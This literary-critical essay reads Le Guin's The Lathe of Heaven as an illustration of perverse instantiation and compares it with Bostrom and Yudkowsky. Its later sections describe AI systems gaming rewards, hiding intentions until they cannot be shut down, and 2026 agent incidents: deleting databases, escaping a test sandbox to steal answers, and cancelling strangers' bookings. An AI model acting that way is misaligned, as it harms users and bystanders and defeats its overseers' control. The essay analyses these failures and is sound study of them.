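# Le Guin's The Lathe of Heaven as a parable of perverse instantiation

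## The novel, its dreams and the idea it illustrates

*The Lathe of Heaven* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Ursula K. Le Guin about a man whose dreams change reality and a psychiatrist who tries to use them. The magazine *Amazing Stories* serialised it in March and May 1971, and Charles Scribner's Sons published it as a book the same year. It won the Locus Award for Best Novel in 1972 and was a finalist for the Hugo and the Nebula. Readers concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, read the story as an illustration of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an agent meets a goal as stated but defeats its purpose. Later readers drew this parallel, since nobody in the novel builds a thinking machine and Bostrom's book on the subject came out in 2014.

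The title comes from the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu, whom Le Guin quotes at the head of chapter 3 in James Legge's translation. Chuang Tzu writes that those who cannot let understanding stop at what they cannot understand "will be destroyed on the lathe of heaven". Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, later wrote to her that the translation was lovely but wrong, since China had no lathes in Chuang Tzu's time.

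The novel is set in Portland, Oregon, in 2002, three decades after its publication, and the problems its psychiatrist later sets out to cure are real. Many of the city's three million people are malnourished, and there is war in the Middle East. The greenhouse effect has melted the snow on Mount Hood and warmed the city's rain. A passage quoted in Biblioklept's *A review of Ursula K. Le Guin's novel The Lathe of Heaven* (2015) gives the temperature as 70°F on the second of March. In chapter 1, a medic complains that 260 children in a single housing complex have kwashiorkor, a disease caused by protein deficiency, and that his requests for rations go unanswered.

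George Orr, the dreamer, is a draftsman. The opening chapter, available in The Portalist's *Read the First Chapter*, shows him sick from a mixture of barbiturates and Dexedrine. He has been taking the drugs for a couple of months to keep himself from dreaming, and has borrowed other people's Pharmacy Cards to get enough of them. The medic has to report him, which means "Voluntary Therapeutic Treatment", and warns him that he faces jail or compulsory therapy in an institution if he will not name a lender. Orr therefore cannot easily leave his psychiatrist, William Haber, an ambitious dream researcher who works out of a windowless office. The third main character, Heather Lelache, is the lawyer Orr turns to when he concludes that Haber is violating his rights.

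### How an effective dream works

Most of Orr's dreams are ordinary, but a few "effective" dreams change reality, including the past, so that almost nobody remembers the earlier world. Orr gives Haber an example in chapter 2, which LitCharts' study guide *The Lathe of Heaven* retells. When Orr was seventeen, his aunt Ethel, who was about thirty and going through a divorce, moved into his family's small apartment and sexually harassed him. He dreamed that she died in a car crash in Los Angeles. When he woke, she was not in the apartment and never had been, because she had died in a crash six weeks before. Orr and his mother both remembered the news of her death, but Orr also remembered Ethel living with them and could find no evidence of it beyond his own memory.

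After an effective dream, the sleeper wakes into a world with its own complete history, in which the change came about some time ago. Nothing vanishes or appears before anyone's eyes. Orr has tried to avoid such dreams ever since. He doubts his right to meddle with the way things go, especially because his unconscious mind does the meddling.

Haber takes all this for a delusion and proposes that Orr dream on purpose, under controlled conditions, so they can find the cause of his fear. The session that follows is the first test of the dreams, and later sessions use the same procedure.

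Orr signs the consent forms and lies down on the couch. Haber presses a hand firmly against his throat, tells him to relax and close his eyes, and hypnotizes him. The same touch will bring back the trance at later sessions. Haber then gives Orr the suggestion, the instruction about what to dream. He tells Orr that he will fall asleep at the word "Antwerp", have a vivid, effective dream about a horse, and stay asleep until he hears his own name three times.

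Haber next uses the Augmentor, a machine that brings on dreaming sleep and strengthens its brain-wave patterns. He developed it from his treatment of a depressed patient who could not sleep, recording the brain waves of dreaming sleep and adapting existing methods of electrical brain stimulation to induce that state. Orr wears a "trancap" fitted with electrodes, and Haber follows the stages of his sleep on an EEG, which traces the electrical activity of the brain. At the word "Antwerp" the lines grow stronger and slower, the mark of sleep without dreams. After a while they quicken, and Orr is dreaming. The subject of the dream comes from Haber's words, and everything else in it comes from Orr.

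Haber lets Orr dream for a while, then wakes him. Orr says he dreamed about the horse in the picture on Haber's wall and asks whether the picture seems odd. Haber chuckles and says it may be a little overdramatic for an office. When the session began, the picture was a photographic mural of Mount Hood, with the blue sky and snow of an earlier climate. It now shows a horse, and in the history everyone else remembers, it always has. When Orr mentions the mountain, Haber suddenly remembers it too. He hides this, tells Orr the horse has been there all along, and offers to call in his receptionist, Miss Crouch, for a second opinion. Orr knows she would honestly agree with Haber.

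The test also shows who keeps a double memory, one of the world before the dream and one of the world after it. Orr explains his own by saying that he was there "at the moment of the change". Haber, who was also there and knew what he had suggested, ends up with both memories, while Miss Crouch, who was outside the room, has only one. Lelache joins them after she sits in on a session. In chapter 7, as LitCharts notes, she sets out for her law firm by a route from the earlier Portland and gets lost. Only these few people can compare a new world with the one it replaced. Everyone else remembers only the new world, so they have no reason to object to it.

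In this first test, Haber asks only for a horse. He does not say which horse, or where, or that anything in the room should change. Orr's sleeping mind supplies all of that. At the second session, Haber has him dream of the horse again. In LitCharts' summary, the horse stands in the office and drops on the rug an enormous pile of dung that looks something like Mount Hood. When Orr wakes, the picture on the wall shows the mountain again. It would be hard to predict that sequence from anything Haber said, but it harms nobody, because only a picture is at stake so far.

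### The plot in outline

Haber now believes that the dreams change reality, but he keeps this to himself. He still tells Orr that they are working towards a cure, while using the suggestions to improve the world. His aims grow quickly from decorating his office to improving the condition of humanity. After each improvement he suggests another, although most arrive in a form he did not intend, including a plague, an invasion by Aliens and a human race with uniformly grey skin.

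Orr sees what is happening but cannot get out of the treatment. He goes to Lelache, who observes a session and leaves remembering two pasts. Later she hypnotises Orr herself, hoping he will dream of a more benevolent Haber. By then Orr has told her about an earlier effective dream that restored the world after a nuclear war destroyed it. Eventually Haber decides he no longer needs a patient. He has Orr dream that his dreams have lost their power, then connects himself to the Augmentor and tries to dream effectively himself.

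For most of the book, Haber states the goal and Orr's sleeping mind brings it about. In the terms of the old genie stories, Haber makes the wishes and the dreaming Orr grants them. Haber asks for something that a plague turns out to provide, but he never asks for the plague itself. This gap between what he asks for and what he gets has attracted readers who worry about AI.

### Perverse instantiation

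Bostrom sets out the idea in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machine intellects that far surpass human ones. Perverse instantiation occurs when such a system meets the stated criteria of its final goal (the goal it pursues for its own sake) in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal".

Bostrom's first example is the goal "Make us smile". A person would think of jokes and good company. John Danaher, who explains the passage in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), attributes this to natural human biases and filters that an AI may lack. Without them, the AI can consider every method that produces smiles, including paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a constant beam. Bostrom adds that the AI prefers paralysis to humour because it achieves the goal to a greater degree, since the smiles never stop.

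Bostrom tries to rule out the trick by changing the goal to making us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles, but the AI then stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles. He thinks the deeper problem is using an outward sign of satisfaction as the goal, so instead of adding more prohibitions he drops smiles and tries "Make us happy", assuming for the sake of argument that programmers could define happiness in code. The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. If the goal is as much pleasure as possible, it would be more efficient to copy human minds into computers, record one minute of drugged ecstasy and replay it for ever on fast hardware, provided that the copies still counted as "us".

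Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to act so as to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience. The AI removes the part of itself that produces guilt. Another of his example goals, maximising future reward, is easy to write down exactly because reinforcement learning already uses it. Reward is a numerical signal that trainers send for good behaviour. Once the AI is powerful enough, it seizes the signal and fixes it at its maximum. Precise wording does not help here, because the programmers precisely defined something other than what they wanted.

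Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine might understand what we meant. But its final goal is to make us happy, which is different from doing what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. It would use its knowledge of their intentions mainly to keep them reassured until they could no longer switch it off. Bostrom warns that failing to think of a perverse instantiation is poor evidence that none exists, when the system searching for one is much shrewder than the people checking. He does not conclude that every possible goal is hopeless, and he leaves for a later chapter the proposal that an AI should aim at what its makers meant.

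The idea of perverse instantiation is older than the term. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed their son. Wiener writes that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. He had already made this comparison in the journal *Science* in 1960.

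Several other kinds of failure resemble perverse instantiation. The closest is the underspecified instruction, which leaves open matters the wisher cares about, so that many outcomes satisfy it. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, argues that Bostrom's smile example is only an underspecified instruction. The goal does not settle what counts as a smile, or whether the AI should maximise the number of smiles, their length or their intensity, and "us" is vague enough to include smiling corpses. If you ask a friend for a sandwich without telling him you are a vegetarian, he does not violate your intentions by bringing ham and cheese.

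He is right about where the blame lies. But an instruction is underspecified before anyone acts on it, while perverse instantiation happens when an agent carries it out. Nearly everything people ask of one another is underspecified, and it usually turns out well enough. Haber's suggestion about the horse was badly underspecified and did no harm. Perverse instantiation also requires an outcome that satisfies the words of the instruction but defeats its purpose.

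Wolf-Brenner also objects that people build AI to find solutions they had not thought of. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its thirty-seventh move astonished its designers. They could hardly have intended a move they had never imagined, so if every unintended method is perverse, this one was too. He suggests that the problem may come from confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated", and distinguishing them does answer the objection. Move 37 surprised the designers but helped give them what they wanted, a win within the rules. A paralysed face would not be what anyone wanted, even if the programmers had anticipated it.

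A side effect is a change that comes with the requested one, though the instruction neither asked for it nor ruled it out. In Haber's office, the horse was the requested change and the missing mountain was the side effect. Bostrom's example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible includes something similar. He classes the case as perverse instantiation if the harm comes from the excess of paperclips, but as infrastructure profusion if it comes from the factories the AI spreads over the Earth to make them, because nobody requested the factories.

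An agent makes a plain error when it fails to meet the stated criteria. Had Orr dreamed of a dog, a better hypnotist or a better machine might have corrected the error. Greater skill does not cure perverse instantiation and can cause it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it gives him helpful answers and earns him money, much as he hoped. His satisfaction grows as the system improves, until it becomes able to put electrodes in his brain.

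## Haber's wishes compared with what he got

Haber's first big wish is for himself, and it turns out better than the wishes he makes for humanity. Some time before chapter 5, he has Orr dream him into the post of Director of the Oregon Oneirological Institute, a centre for dream research. The Institute did not exist a week earlier, but Haber now remembers founding it eighteen months ago. He also has an enormous window with a view of the river and the mountains. He grumbles about the paperwork and has had to give up every patient except Orr, but these are small side effects.

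| Wish | What the wisher asks for | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haber's career (before ch. 5) | The directorship | He has founded and runs an institute | Success |
| Overpopulation (ch. 5) | An "uncrowded" world | A past plague has killed six billion people | Underspecified instruction and perverse instantiation |
| War (ch. 6) | "Peace as a universal lifestyle on Earth" | Humanity unites against Aliens on the Moon | Perverse instantiation |
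| Lelache's wish (ch. 7) | An honest Haber without hunger for power; no Aliens on the Moon | Haber turns candid but stays ambitious; the Aliens land on Earth | First part half met; second part perverse instantiation |
| The invasion (ch. 8) | Peace for "everybody" | The Aliens prove peaceful | Success |
| Racism (ch. 9) | "No more color problems" | Everyone is grey and always has been | Perverse instantiation, though Haber is content |
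| Orr's cure (ch. 10) | An end to effective dreams | Orr dreams like anyone else | Success |

### An uncrowded world

Lelache observes the session in chapter 5, so Haber has to sound like an ordinary therapist. He asks the hypnotised Orr to name something that worries him, and Orr answers "overpopulation". Haber suggests that this may be a metaphor for fears about intimacy and "unfreedom", then tells him to dream of an "uncrowded" world. Haber resents having to be so vague in front of Lelache, but he thinks an abstract suggestion might provoke less resistance. He believes resistance is why Orr has been taking his suggestions too literally, and he has been changing his approach at every session to get round it.

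As Orr dreams, the towers outside the window disappear. Portland now has about 100,000 people, because years ago air pollutants turned into "virulent carcinogens" and caused a plague. Haber remembers both a world of almost seven billion people and a world of one billion. When Orr wakes, he describes digging ditches for the Interment Corps and burying heaps of naked, starved bodies.

Haber's instruction was underspecified because he did not state that nobody should have to die. Orr dreamed about the actual number of people on Earth, which was what Haber secretly wanted. Since effective dreams rewrite the past, the dream could have reduced that number harmlessly, for example through a few generations of smaller families. Haber thinks of Orr's mind as literal, but the word doesn't describe this case very well. To take an instruction literally is to stick to its words where the speaker meant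 something looser, and no strict sense of "uncrowded" calls for anyone's death. A literal-minded dreamer might well have followed the talk of metaphor and dreamed of a bigger apartment or an empty subway car.

It is harder to decide whether the plague is also a perverse instantiation, because Haber comes to accept it. He first asks himself "what has Orr done?", which suggests that he didn't intend it. But he soon reminds Orr that famine has ended in South America, Africa and Asia, and once he is alone he drinks a bourbon "to a better world". LitCharts reads this as utilitarian reasoning, in which the comfort of later generations outweighs six billion deaths and the dream therefore served Haber's purpose.

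But Haber takes up the defence only after the deaths have happened. People worry about overpopulation largely because crowded people go hungry, and relieving it is meant to improve those people's lives, but the plague killed about six in seven of them. Bostrom's definition depends on the intentions behind the goal, and Haber's shock is good evidence that he did not intend the deaths. So this should count as perverse instantiation, made possible by a badly underspecified instruction. His later approval makes it a less clear example than the one that follows.

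The survivors do live better in some ways. In chapter 6 Orr has a three-bedroom apartment and more food in his refrigerator than he could have imagined in his earlier life. Factories no longer give off fumes, but there are no birds either, and the polluted air still kills about one newborn in four. The war in the Near East has got worse. Haber had not asked for any change to the war, and he turns to it the next day.

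### Peace on Earth

Orr arrives at that session demanding a cure. Haber dismisses the demand and gives him an injection to weaken his resistance to hypnosis. Orr has seen the headlines and can guess what Haber will tell him to dream. He dreams that he is walking down an old road behind a goose when a star swells, reddens and explodes. He wakes trembling and insists on knowing exactly what Haber told him, and for once Haber plays him the tape.

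According to LitCharts, Haber asks on the tape for a world without war, mass killing, genocide, or nuclear and biological weapons, which he calls "peace as a universal lifestyle on Earth". In the new history, the nations have stopped fighting one another to face a "common foe", the Aliens, who have attacked the human base on the Moon and killed forty men. Lelache's husband dies in the Near East in both of the pasts she remembers. In the later one, he is killed a day before the attack on the Moon and three days before the ceasefire, so the war on Earth ended within about two days of the attack.

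Haber's wish for peace is the novel's closest match to Bostrom's definition. Haber is specific this time, listing the evils he wants gone and where he wants them gone from. When Orr reviews the tape, he concludes that his dream technically followed the instructions, since all the violence took place in space. But the purpose of asking for peace is that people no longer have to fight or fear attack, and they now face an enemy they know almost nothing about.

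The Aliens caused the peace, whereas the mountain's disappearance from Haber's wall when the horse arrived was only a side effect. The nations made their truce because of the threat from the Moon, so Haber's wish to end war was fulfilled through a new war.

One could object that a planet arming itself against invaders isn't at peace, let alone as a "lifestyle", so the dream simply failed to meet the stated goal rather than perversely fulfilling it. The objection has some force, and the answer to it depends mostly on the words "on Earth". Haber does not treat the dream as a failure. After a calculated pause, he compliments Orr on the subtlety of using "the Defense of Earth" as a symbol of peace.

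Orr agrees with Haber that ending the war was good, but he says his subconscious cannot conceive of a wholly peaceful world, so it supplied a different war. If he can put Aliens on the Moon, he says, he does not know what he will do next. In a passage that Biblioklept quotes, he asks Haber how to keep such things "from getting loose" and protests that he isn't in control. If Orr is right, more careful wording would have been of limited help, because he could not imagine the peace he was told to dream.

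### Two attempts at repair

Lelache is the first to try to undo the damage. In chapter 7 she finds Orr in a cabin in the Siuslaw National Forest, where he has kept himself awake for days with strong coffee because he is afraid to dream. She has no training and no Augmentor, so she has him stare into the flame of a lamp. Once he is in a trance, she suggests that Haber will be honest with him and no longer hungry for power, and that the Aliens will no longer be on the Moon.

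Before morning the ground shakes, sirens start, and Orr wakes to tell Lelache that the Aliens have landed in Oregon. The dream has fulfilled her instruction literally. She wanted the Aliens gone, or at least no danger to anyone, but she specified only that they should leave the Moon, and the dream moved them somewhere much worse. Like "uncrowded", her instruction was underspecified, and the result satisfies every word of it but defeats its purpose.

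Her suggestion about Haber partly works. In chapter 8 he discusses the effective dreams openly for the first time, and Orr tells him how nice it is to be able to talk about them. The dream may have made Haber honest, or he may simply have no time for pretence during an invasion. He still wants power, and before the chapter ends he has decided that he alone will lead the country out of the mess. His new frankness does Orr little good. In chapter 9 Haber tells him outright to expect drugs or a legal order if he stops cooperating.

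The invasion does terrible damage, most of it from human weapons. Washington State and California fire missiles at the Alien ships, and the ships turn the missiles back on Oregon. One hits Mount Hood and sets off an eruption. By the time Orr and Lelache reach the Institute, Haber has worked out how to make the Augmentor reproduce the brain waves of Orr's dreams, and he expects to be able to give Orr exactly the dream he wants. But explosions drown out his hypnosis tape and a ship comes towards the broken window, so he kneels at Orr's ear and begs him to stop the invasion and bring peace for "everybody".

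This improvised wish comes closer to what the wisher meant than any other wish for humanity in the novel. The ship breaks through the window frame and a creature like a giant sea turtle climbs out, pointing a metal rod at Haber. The rod turns out to be a translating device, which the Alien uses to explain that its people are peaceful. When Haber wakes Orr and asks what he dreamed, Orr describes the same scene. Haber is annoyed because he thinks Orr is only remembering what just happened and the dream has changed nothing. Orr then explains that the Aliens hadn't realised they needed to speak to humans, and that Earth's own Air Force has been causing the casualties. Haber telephones Washington at Orr's urging to have the attack called off.

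The three wishes are a fair test of whether one wish can correct another. Haber asked for peace on Earth and got war on the Moon. When Lelache asked for the Aliens to leave the Moon, the result was war on Earth. Each wish named a place, and the trouble appeared outside it. The third wish covered "everybody", which includes the Aliens and leaves no one out. This doesn't show that broad wishes are safe, since "uncrowded" was just as broad and six billion people died as a result.

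Even the successful repair did not put things back as they were. By chapter 9, further dreams have made the landing mild. The Aliens sent word of their intentions in advance and apologised for the war in space, and many of them now run small businesses. But they are still on Earth, and they are there because Haber once asked for peace in the Near East. Mount Hood is also still an active volcano, even though the missile strike that set it off never happened in the latest version of history.

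### A world without race

By chapter 9 Haber has had Orr dream a new system of government. Portland is the capital of the planet, and Haber runs HURAD, the core of the World Planning Center, where "the great decisions" are made. Sample Reality's *The Color of Battleships*, an essay on race in the novel, quotes his suggestion for ending racism, that there should be "no more color problems" and no more questions of race. Everyone now has, and has always had, skin "the color of battleships".

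A passage in Shmoop's *The Lathe of Heaven Race Quotes* shows how far back the change goes. Orr searches his memory of the new past and finds no speech on the battlefield at Gettysburg and no historical figure named Martin Luther King. These losses seem to him "a small price to pay" for abolishing racial prejudice throughout history. The thought is reasonable, at least at first, because nobody would have needed King's speeches if the injustice he fought had never existed.

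Then Orr goes to meet Lelache for lunch and can't find her name in the telephone book. He concludes that she was never born. The dream has removed racism by removing the differences that racists cared about, much as Bostrom's AI avoids a bad conscience by removing its own capacity for guilt. Most people who want racism to end want people of different colours to live together without contempt or fear, which is impossible in a world where everyone is the same colour.

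Haber's wish seems better described as perverse instantiation than as a success with side effects, provided that his purpose was the ordinary one of ending a cruelty between people. His wording gives the second reading some support, since a man who asks for an end to "color problems" has already half identified the problem with colour. He is also delighted with the result, and judged only by his satisfaction, Lelache's disappearance is a side effect of a successful wish, but a wisher can fail to notice that he has lost something he had good reason to keep.

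The grey world may not have ended the cruelty. On his way from lunch, Orr sees a crowd around a man whom a citizen has arrested for having cancer. Sample Reality's essay, drawing on Toni Morrison's criticism, interprets the sick as outcasts who replace a despised race. A commenter on Mixed Race America's *Book Review* (2009), a blog post about the novel, described being taken for a dozen different ethnicities and also doubted that grey skin would stop people from deciding who is "us". The blog's author replied that people are so fond of hierarchies that they would probably find another way to rank themselves.

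Critics have also objected to how Le Guin handles Lelache. Orr reasons that she "could not have been born gray", because her brown colour was "an essential part of her, not an accident", and he traces both her anger and her gentleness to her mixed descent. Shmoop's *Heather Lelache* calls these sentiments "kind of racist", though well meant, and a reader commenting on Reactor's *Effective Dreaming* (2009) quibbled with the idea that her blackness was essential to her. The complaint is fair as far as Orr's reasoning goes, because he speaks lovingly but still assumes, as racists do, that skin colour determines temperament.

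Chapter 7 suggests a better explanation of why Lelache is missing. Her Black father and white mother met at a political rally, and she says that her father both loved her mother and hated her for being white. Without race in history, that couple would have no particular reason to meet or marry. Lelache would then be absent for the same reason as King, because the events that produced her never took place. This explanation doesn't require her colour to have fixed her character.

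Orr's own dreams also count against his theory, because he later dreams up a grey Heather, gentle and rather timid, as his wife. A reviewer on BookWyrm, a social network for readers, calls her a shadow of the earlier woman and complains that Orr can define her only by her relationship to himself. When the brown Heather returns near the end of the book, Orr notices that his wife was "a far gentler person than this one" (also quoted on Shmoop). The contrast restores Heather as a person in her own right, but it also ties her fierceness to her colour again.

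The same reviewer objects that two white men set out to solve racism without consulting the people it harms most. That omission matters for Lelache, who tells Orr in the cabin that she has never worked out what colour she is. He answers that she is brown, "the color of the earth". If anyone had asked her what an end to racism should look like, she presumably would not have described a world in which she didn't exist.

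### Cancer and the killing of the sick

None of the sessions the novel dramatises includes a suggestion about cancer, so Haber's wishes do not include one in which he asks for an end to cancer and gets a society that kills cancer patients. The disease first recedes as a by-product of the "uncrowded" dream, because people who survive the carcinogens of the Plague and its aftermath are more or less immune.

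The killings happen in the grey world of chapter 9, where communicable and hereditary diseases are crimes and any citizen with a Civic Responsibility Certificate may carry a hypodermic gun. Orr sees a man with terminal cancer under arrest, and the citizen who caught him kills him on the spot. Puzzled that anyone could have cancer after the Plague, Orr concludes that the Plague must have happened in a different version of history. Later the same day, as LitCharts recounts, Haber lists the elimination of cancer among his and Orr's achievements, but he doesn't explain how the dead man could have had it.

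Haber does not treat the killings as an accident, either. When Orr brings up what he saw, Haber sympathises with how hard it is to accept "controlled violence for the good of the community". Orr hears something false in his voice and wonders whether Haber likes the world he has made. Without the wording of Haber's suggestion, we cannot tell whether this is perverse instantiation. It would be if he had asked for a healthier population and the dream had produced executions, but he may have wanted the policy or something near it, in which case he achieved a bad goal.

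### The last wish

In chapter 10 Haber gives Orr the cure he has been asking for since the beginning, and it works. Haber's motives are mixed, since he thinks he no longer needs his patient, but the cure causes no plague or invasion.

That makes it hard to accept the claim in *Dragons Are People Too*, a Lit Hub essay on Le Guin, that every well-intentioned action in the novel comes with unintended consequences. The claim holds for the three large wishes the essay mentions, about race, war and overpopulation. But the plea for peace for "everybody" was also well intentioned, and it ended the fighting. Haber's promotions also gave him very nearly what he wanted, until he was what LitCharts' *Dr. William Haber Character Analysis* calls "the most powerful person on the planet". Orr's sleeping mind could evidently carry out a wish as intended, and it did so most reliably when Haber wanted something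 for himself.

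## How far the comparison with AI holds

Few people have compared the novel with AI in any detail. Writers illustrating AI misalignment usually choose older stories. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* lists King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, genies and some golems of Jewish tradition. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the computer scientists Schneier and Raghavan also start with Midas and go on to Frankenstein, Asimov's robots and *Jurassic Park*, but don't mention Le Guin.

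The comparison with Haber comes mostly from online discussions among people who worry about AI. The fullest version likens his project to building an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities, to turn the world into a utopia. Unlimited power lets him pursue his goal without constraint, which damages whatever the goal leaves out. In this reading, the fault lies both in Haber's imprecise instructions and in Orr's sleeping mind, which fills the gaps with whatever it comes up with and has no great moral sense. For AI, the first problem suggests writing better goals, and the second suggests building a better mind to carry them out.

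The analogy rests on five premises:

1. The wisher gives the goal in words.
2. The wish-granter brings about something that satisfies the words.
3. The words leave out much that the wisher values.
4. The wish-granter is powerful enough for the omissions to matter.
5. The wisher sees the mistake only after the change.

### Giving a goal in words

Haber speaks to Orr in plain English, and in this respect the novel resembles present AI more closely than Bostrom's book does. Bostrom imagined programmers having to define happiness in code. People now type ordinary sentences to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and some can send email and move money for their users.

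But an AI system's aims emerge from training on examples and rewards, not from a typed request. For that reason, a commenter on *AI Fables*, a forum post asking for short stories about AI risk, used the word "mindsink" for stories about neutral genies, in which the AI does what you asked but not what you wanted. The commenter had written some of these stories before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) took over the field, when it still seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. The commenter argued that nobody can now give a system preferences that will hold as it becomes smarter. Another commenter disagreed, saying that such stories show why the wish has to be right and that developers may yet be able to make an AI want particular things.

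The "mindsink" objection weakens the comparison with AI more for the Midas story than for Le Guin's novel. Haber did not make Orr's mind and cannot choose its fears or associations; he can only give it instructions. *AI Fables* says that djinn and golem stories illustrate outer misalignment, where the stated objective is itself wrong, and asks for a fable about inner misalignment, where a system comes out of training with aims that differ from the objective. *The Lathe of Heaven* has something of both. "Uncrowded" was a bad objective, and by Orr's own account, his subconscious could not conceive of the peace Haber described.

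### Doing what the words say

Most of Haber's large wishes come true literally, although Lelache's attempt to reform him shows that a wish can also be partly met. Schneier and Raghavan describe three AI incidents from 2026. In April, an agent doing a routine task for a company ran into a problem and, in trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model broke out onto the open internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. In the third case, reported in August, an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

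Schneier and Raghavan group these incidents together as tasks completed in ways contrary to what the people in charge intended. They are rather different under the definitions that fit Haber's wishes. Losing the database was a side effect of the repair. The gym booking got the user a place in the class but harmed strangers. The hacking test is the best match for perverse instantiation, because such tests are meant to measure what a model can do and stolen answers defeat that purpose, although the break-in was itself fairly convincing evidence of hacking ability. It is also a case of specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The three incidents show that such things happen, but not how often.

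Schneier and Raghavan also imagine an insurance agent that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. Orr solves overpopulation in a similar way, by eliminating much of the population.

### What the words leave out

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that a wish always omits something important in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times as often as heads.

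Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The Pump does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding prohibitions, but you also care whether she is burned or terrified and, to some extent, whether the family dog survives. With each prohibition you add another of your own judgements, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

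He also explains that the wish sounds safe to the person making it because people do not consider plans they would find appalling. Some early biologists expected that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would limit their own breeding. When researchers enforced this kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, with young females especially likely to be eaten. Haber wanted fewer people in the world, and his dismay after the plague suggests that he too had not thought about how the number would come down.

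This premise applies about equally to Haber and to someone typing a request to an AI agent, since neither can list everything that matters. In ordinary life the omissions rarely hurt anyone, because the person receiving the request shares most of the values it leaves out.

### Power, and finding out too late

Orr has more power than any machine could, because his dreams change the past, while an AI can act only on the future. The Outcome Pump stays within the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too improbable, it breaks down before delivering it. This difference in power matters less to the analogy than it might seem, because a wish-granter needs only enough power to do serious harm before anyone stops it. An AI agent with a company's passwords already has that much power on a small scale.

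The rewriting of history makes the novel's mistakes unusually hard to notice. Almost nobody in the new Portland knows that six billion people died because of a dream, whereas the company that lost its database knew that it had once had one. AI developers can also test a system before they release it. Haber had a trial run too, but the dream that changed a picture into one of a horse could hardly have warned him about a plague.

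Being able to test a system is less reassuring if the system can get round the safeguards. Yudkowsky's Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and its settings make any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. After the explosion, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he gets there. His death fits the Pump's settings because he can no longer press the button, and the Pump produces this result without any intent to deceive him. Bostrom's superintelligence would deliberately achieve a similar result by keeping its makers reassured.

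Bostrom describes the danger of a wish-granter that will not let itself be stopped. In the novel, Orr's dreams grant the wishes, and he wants them to stop. He took drugs to keep himself from dreaming, and once he is in treatment he asks Haber to cure him, but Haber, who makes the wishes, refuses to let him stop. Readers who take the story as a warning about machines escaping control therefore have to overlook what Orr does.

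### Orr does not search for the best outcome

The main objection to the analogy concerns how the wishes come true. Bostrom's superintelligence is an optimiser that searches for the outcome that scores highest by its goal, as when it paralyses people's faces into smiles. A more capable system searches more widely and is more likely to find a solution that nobody thought to forbid.

Orr's dreams show little sign of such a search. If his sleeping mind had been looking for the least crowded world, it would not have left a billion people alive. An attack from the Moon is also a poor way to secure peace on Earth, since the attackers may come closer, as they soon do. A planet with no people would have been far more reliably peaceful. The exception is the grey world, which looks more like the work of an optimiser because it removes every difference of skin colour from the whole of history.

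Dreams work by association. When Haber mentions a horse, Orr dreams of the picture on the wall. When Haber mentions peace, Orr cannot picture a world without war, so he dreams the war into another place. Haber's instructions go wrong because Orr imagines too little, whereas Bostrom fears a machine that can imagine far more than its makers. Nothing in the novel suggests that a better dreamer would have done more damage, so it does not support the claim that perverse instantiation gets worse as a system becomes more capable.

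Haber blames the failures on Orr's resistance. A reader's review on The StoryGraph quotes his complaint that he has to instil social responsibility in Orr by hypnosis, and that every time it is "thwarted, spoiled". If he is right, Orr is more like a hostile genie than a neutral one, keeping to the letter of the wish in order to ruin it. But a mind set on thwarting Haber would hardly have made him Director of an institute and then one of the rulers of the world. It also granted his plea for peace for "everybody" almost exactly as he meant it, which counts against the idea that it objected only to his plans for other people. Association explains this mixture of successes and failures better than sabotage does.

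The Outcome Pump helps to show how much of the analogy holds for a system without a mind. It cannot misunderstand the user or resent him, but it still kills his mother because the measure it uses to make some futures more likely than others leaves out whether she survives. Like an effective dream, it produces both a result and a history of how that result came about, and the user chooses only the result.

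| | Orr's dreaming mind | Outcome Pump | Bostrom's superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the wisher state the goal? | In speech, under hypnosis | With a photograph and a measure of distance | In code or through a reward signal |
| Does it understand what the wisher meant? | Orr does when awake; asleep, it is unclear | No | Possibly very well |
| Does it favour the highest-scoring outcome? | There is little sign of it | Yes, by changing the odds | Yes, by searching for it |
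| Can the wisher stop it? | Yes, and Orr wants him to | The button exists but the user cannot reach it | Only while it is weak |

The novel illustrates well how a wish can go wrong without an optimiser, as long as the wisher leaves the means open and something with different priorities, or none, determines them. It is a weaker illustration of Bostrom's argument, which depends on an optimiser searching for ways to satisfy its goal. Present AI agents fall somewhere between Orr's dreams and Bostrom's optimiser. They can pursue a task with great persistence, but an agent asked to book a gym class has no reason to keep booking classes once it has booked one.

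### Understanding a wish and acting on it

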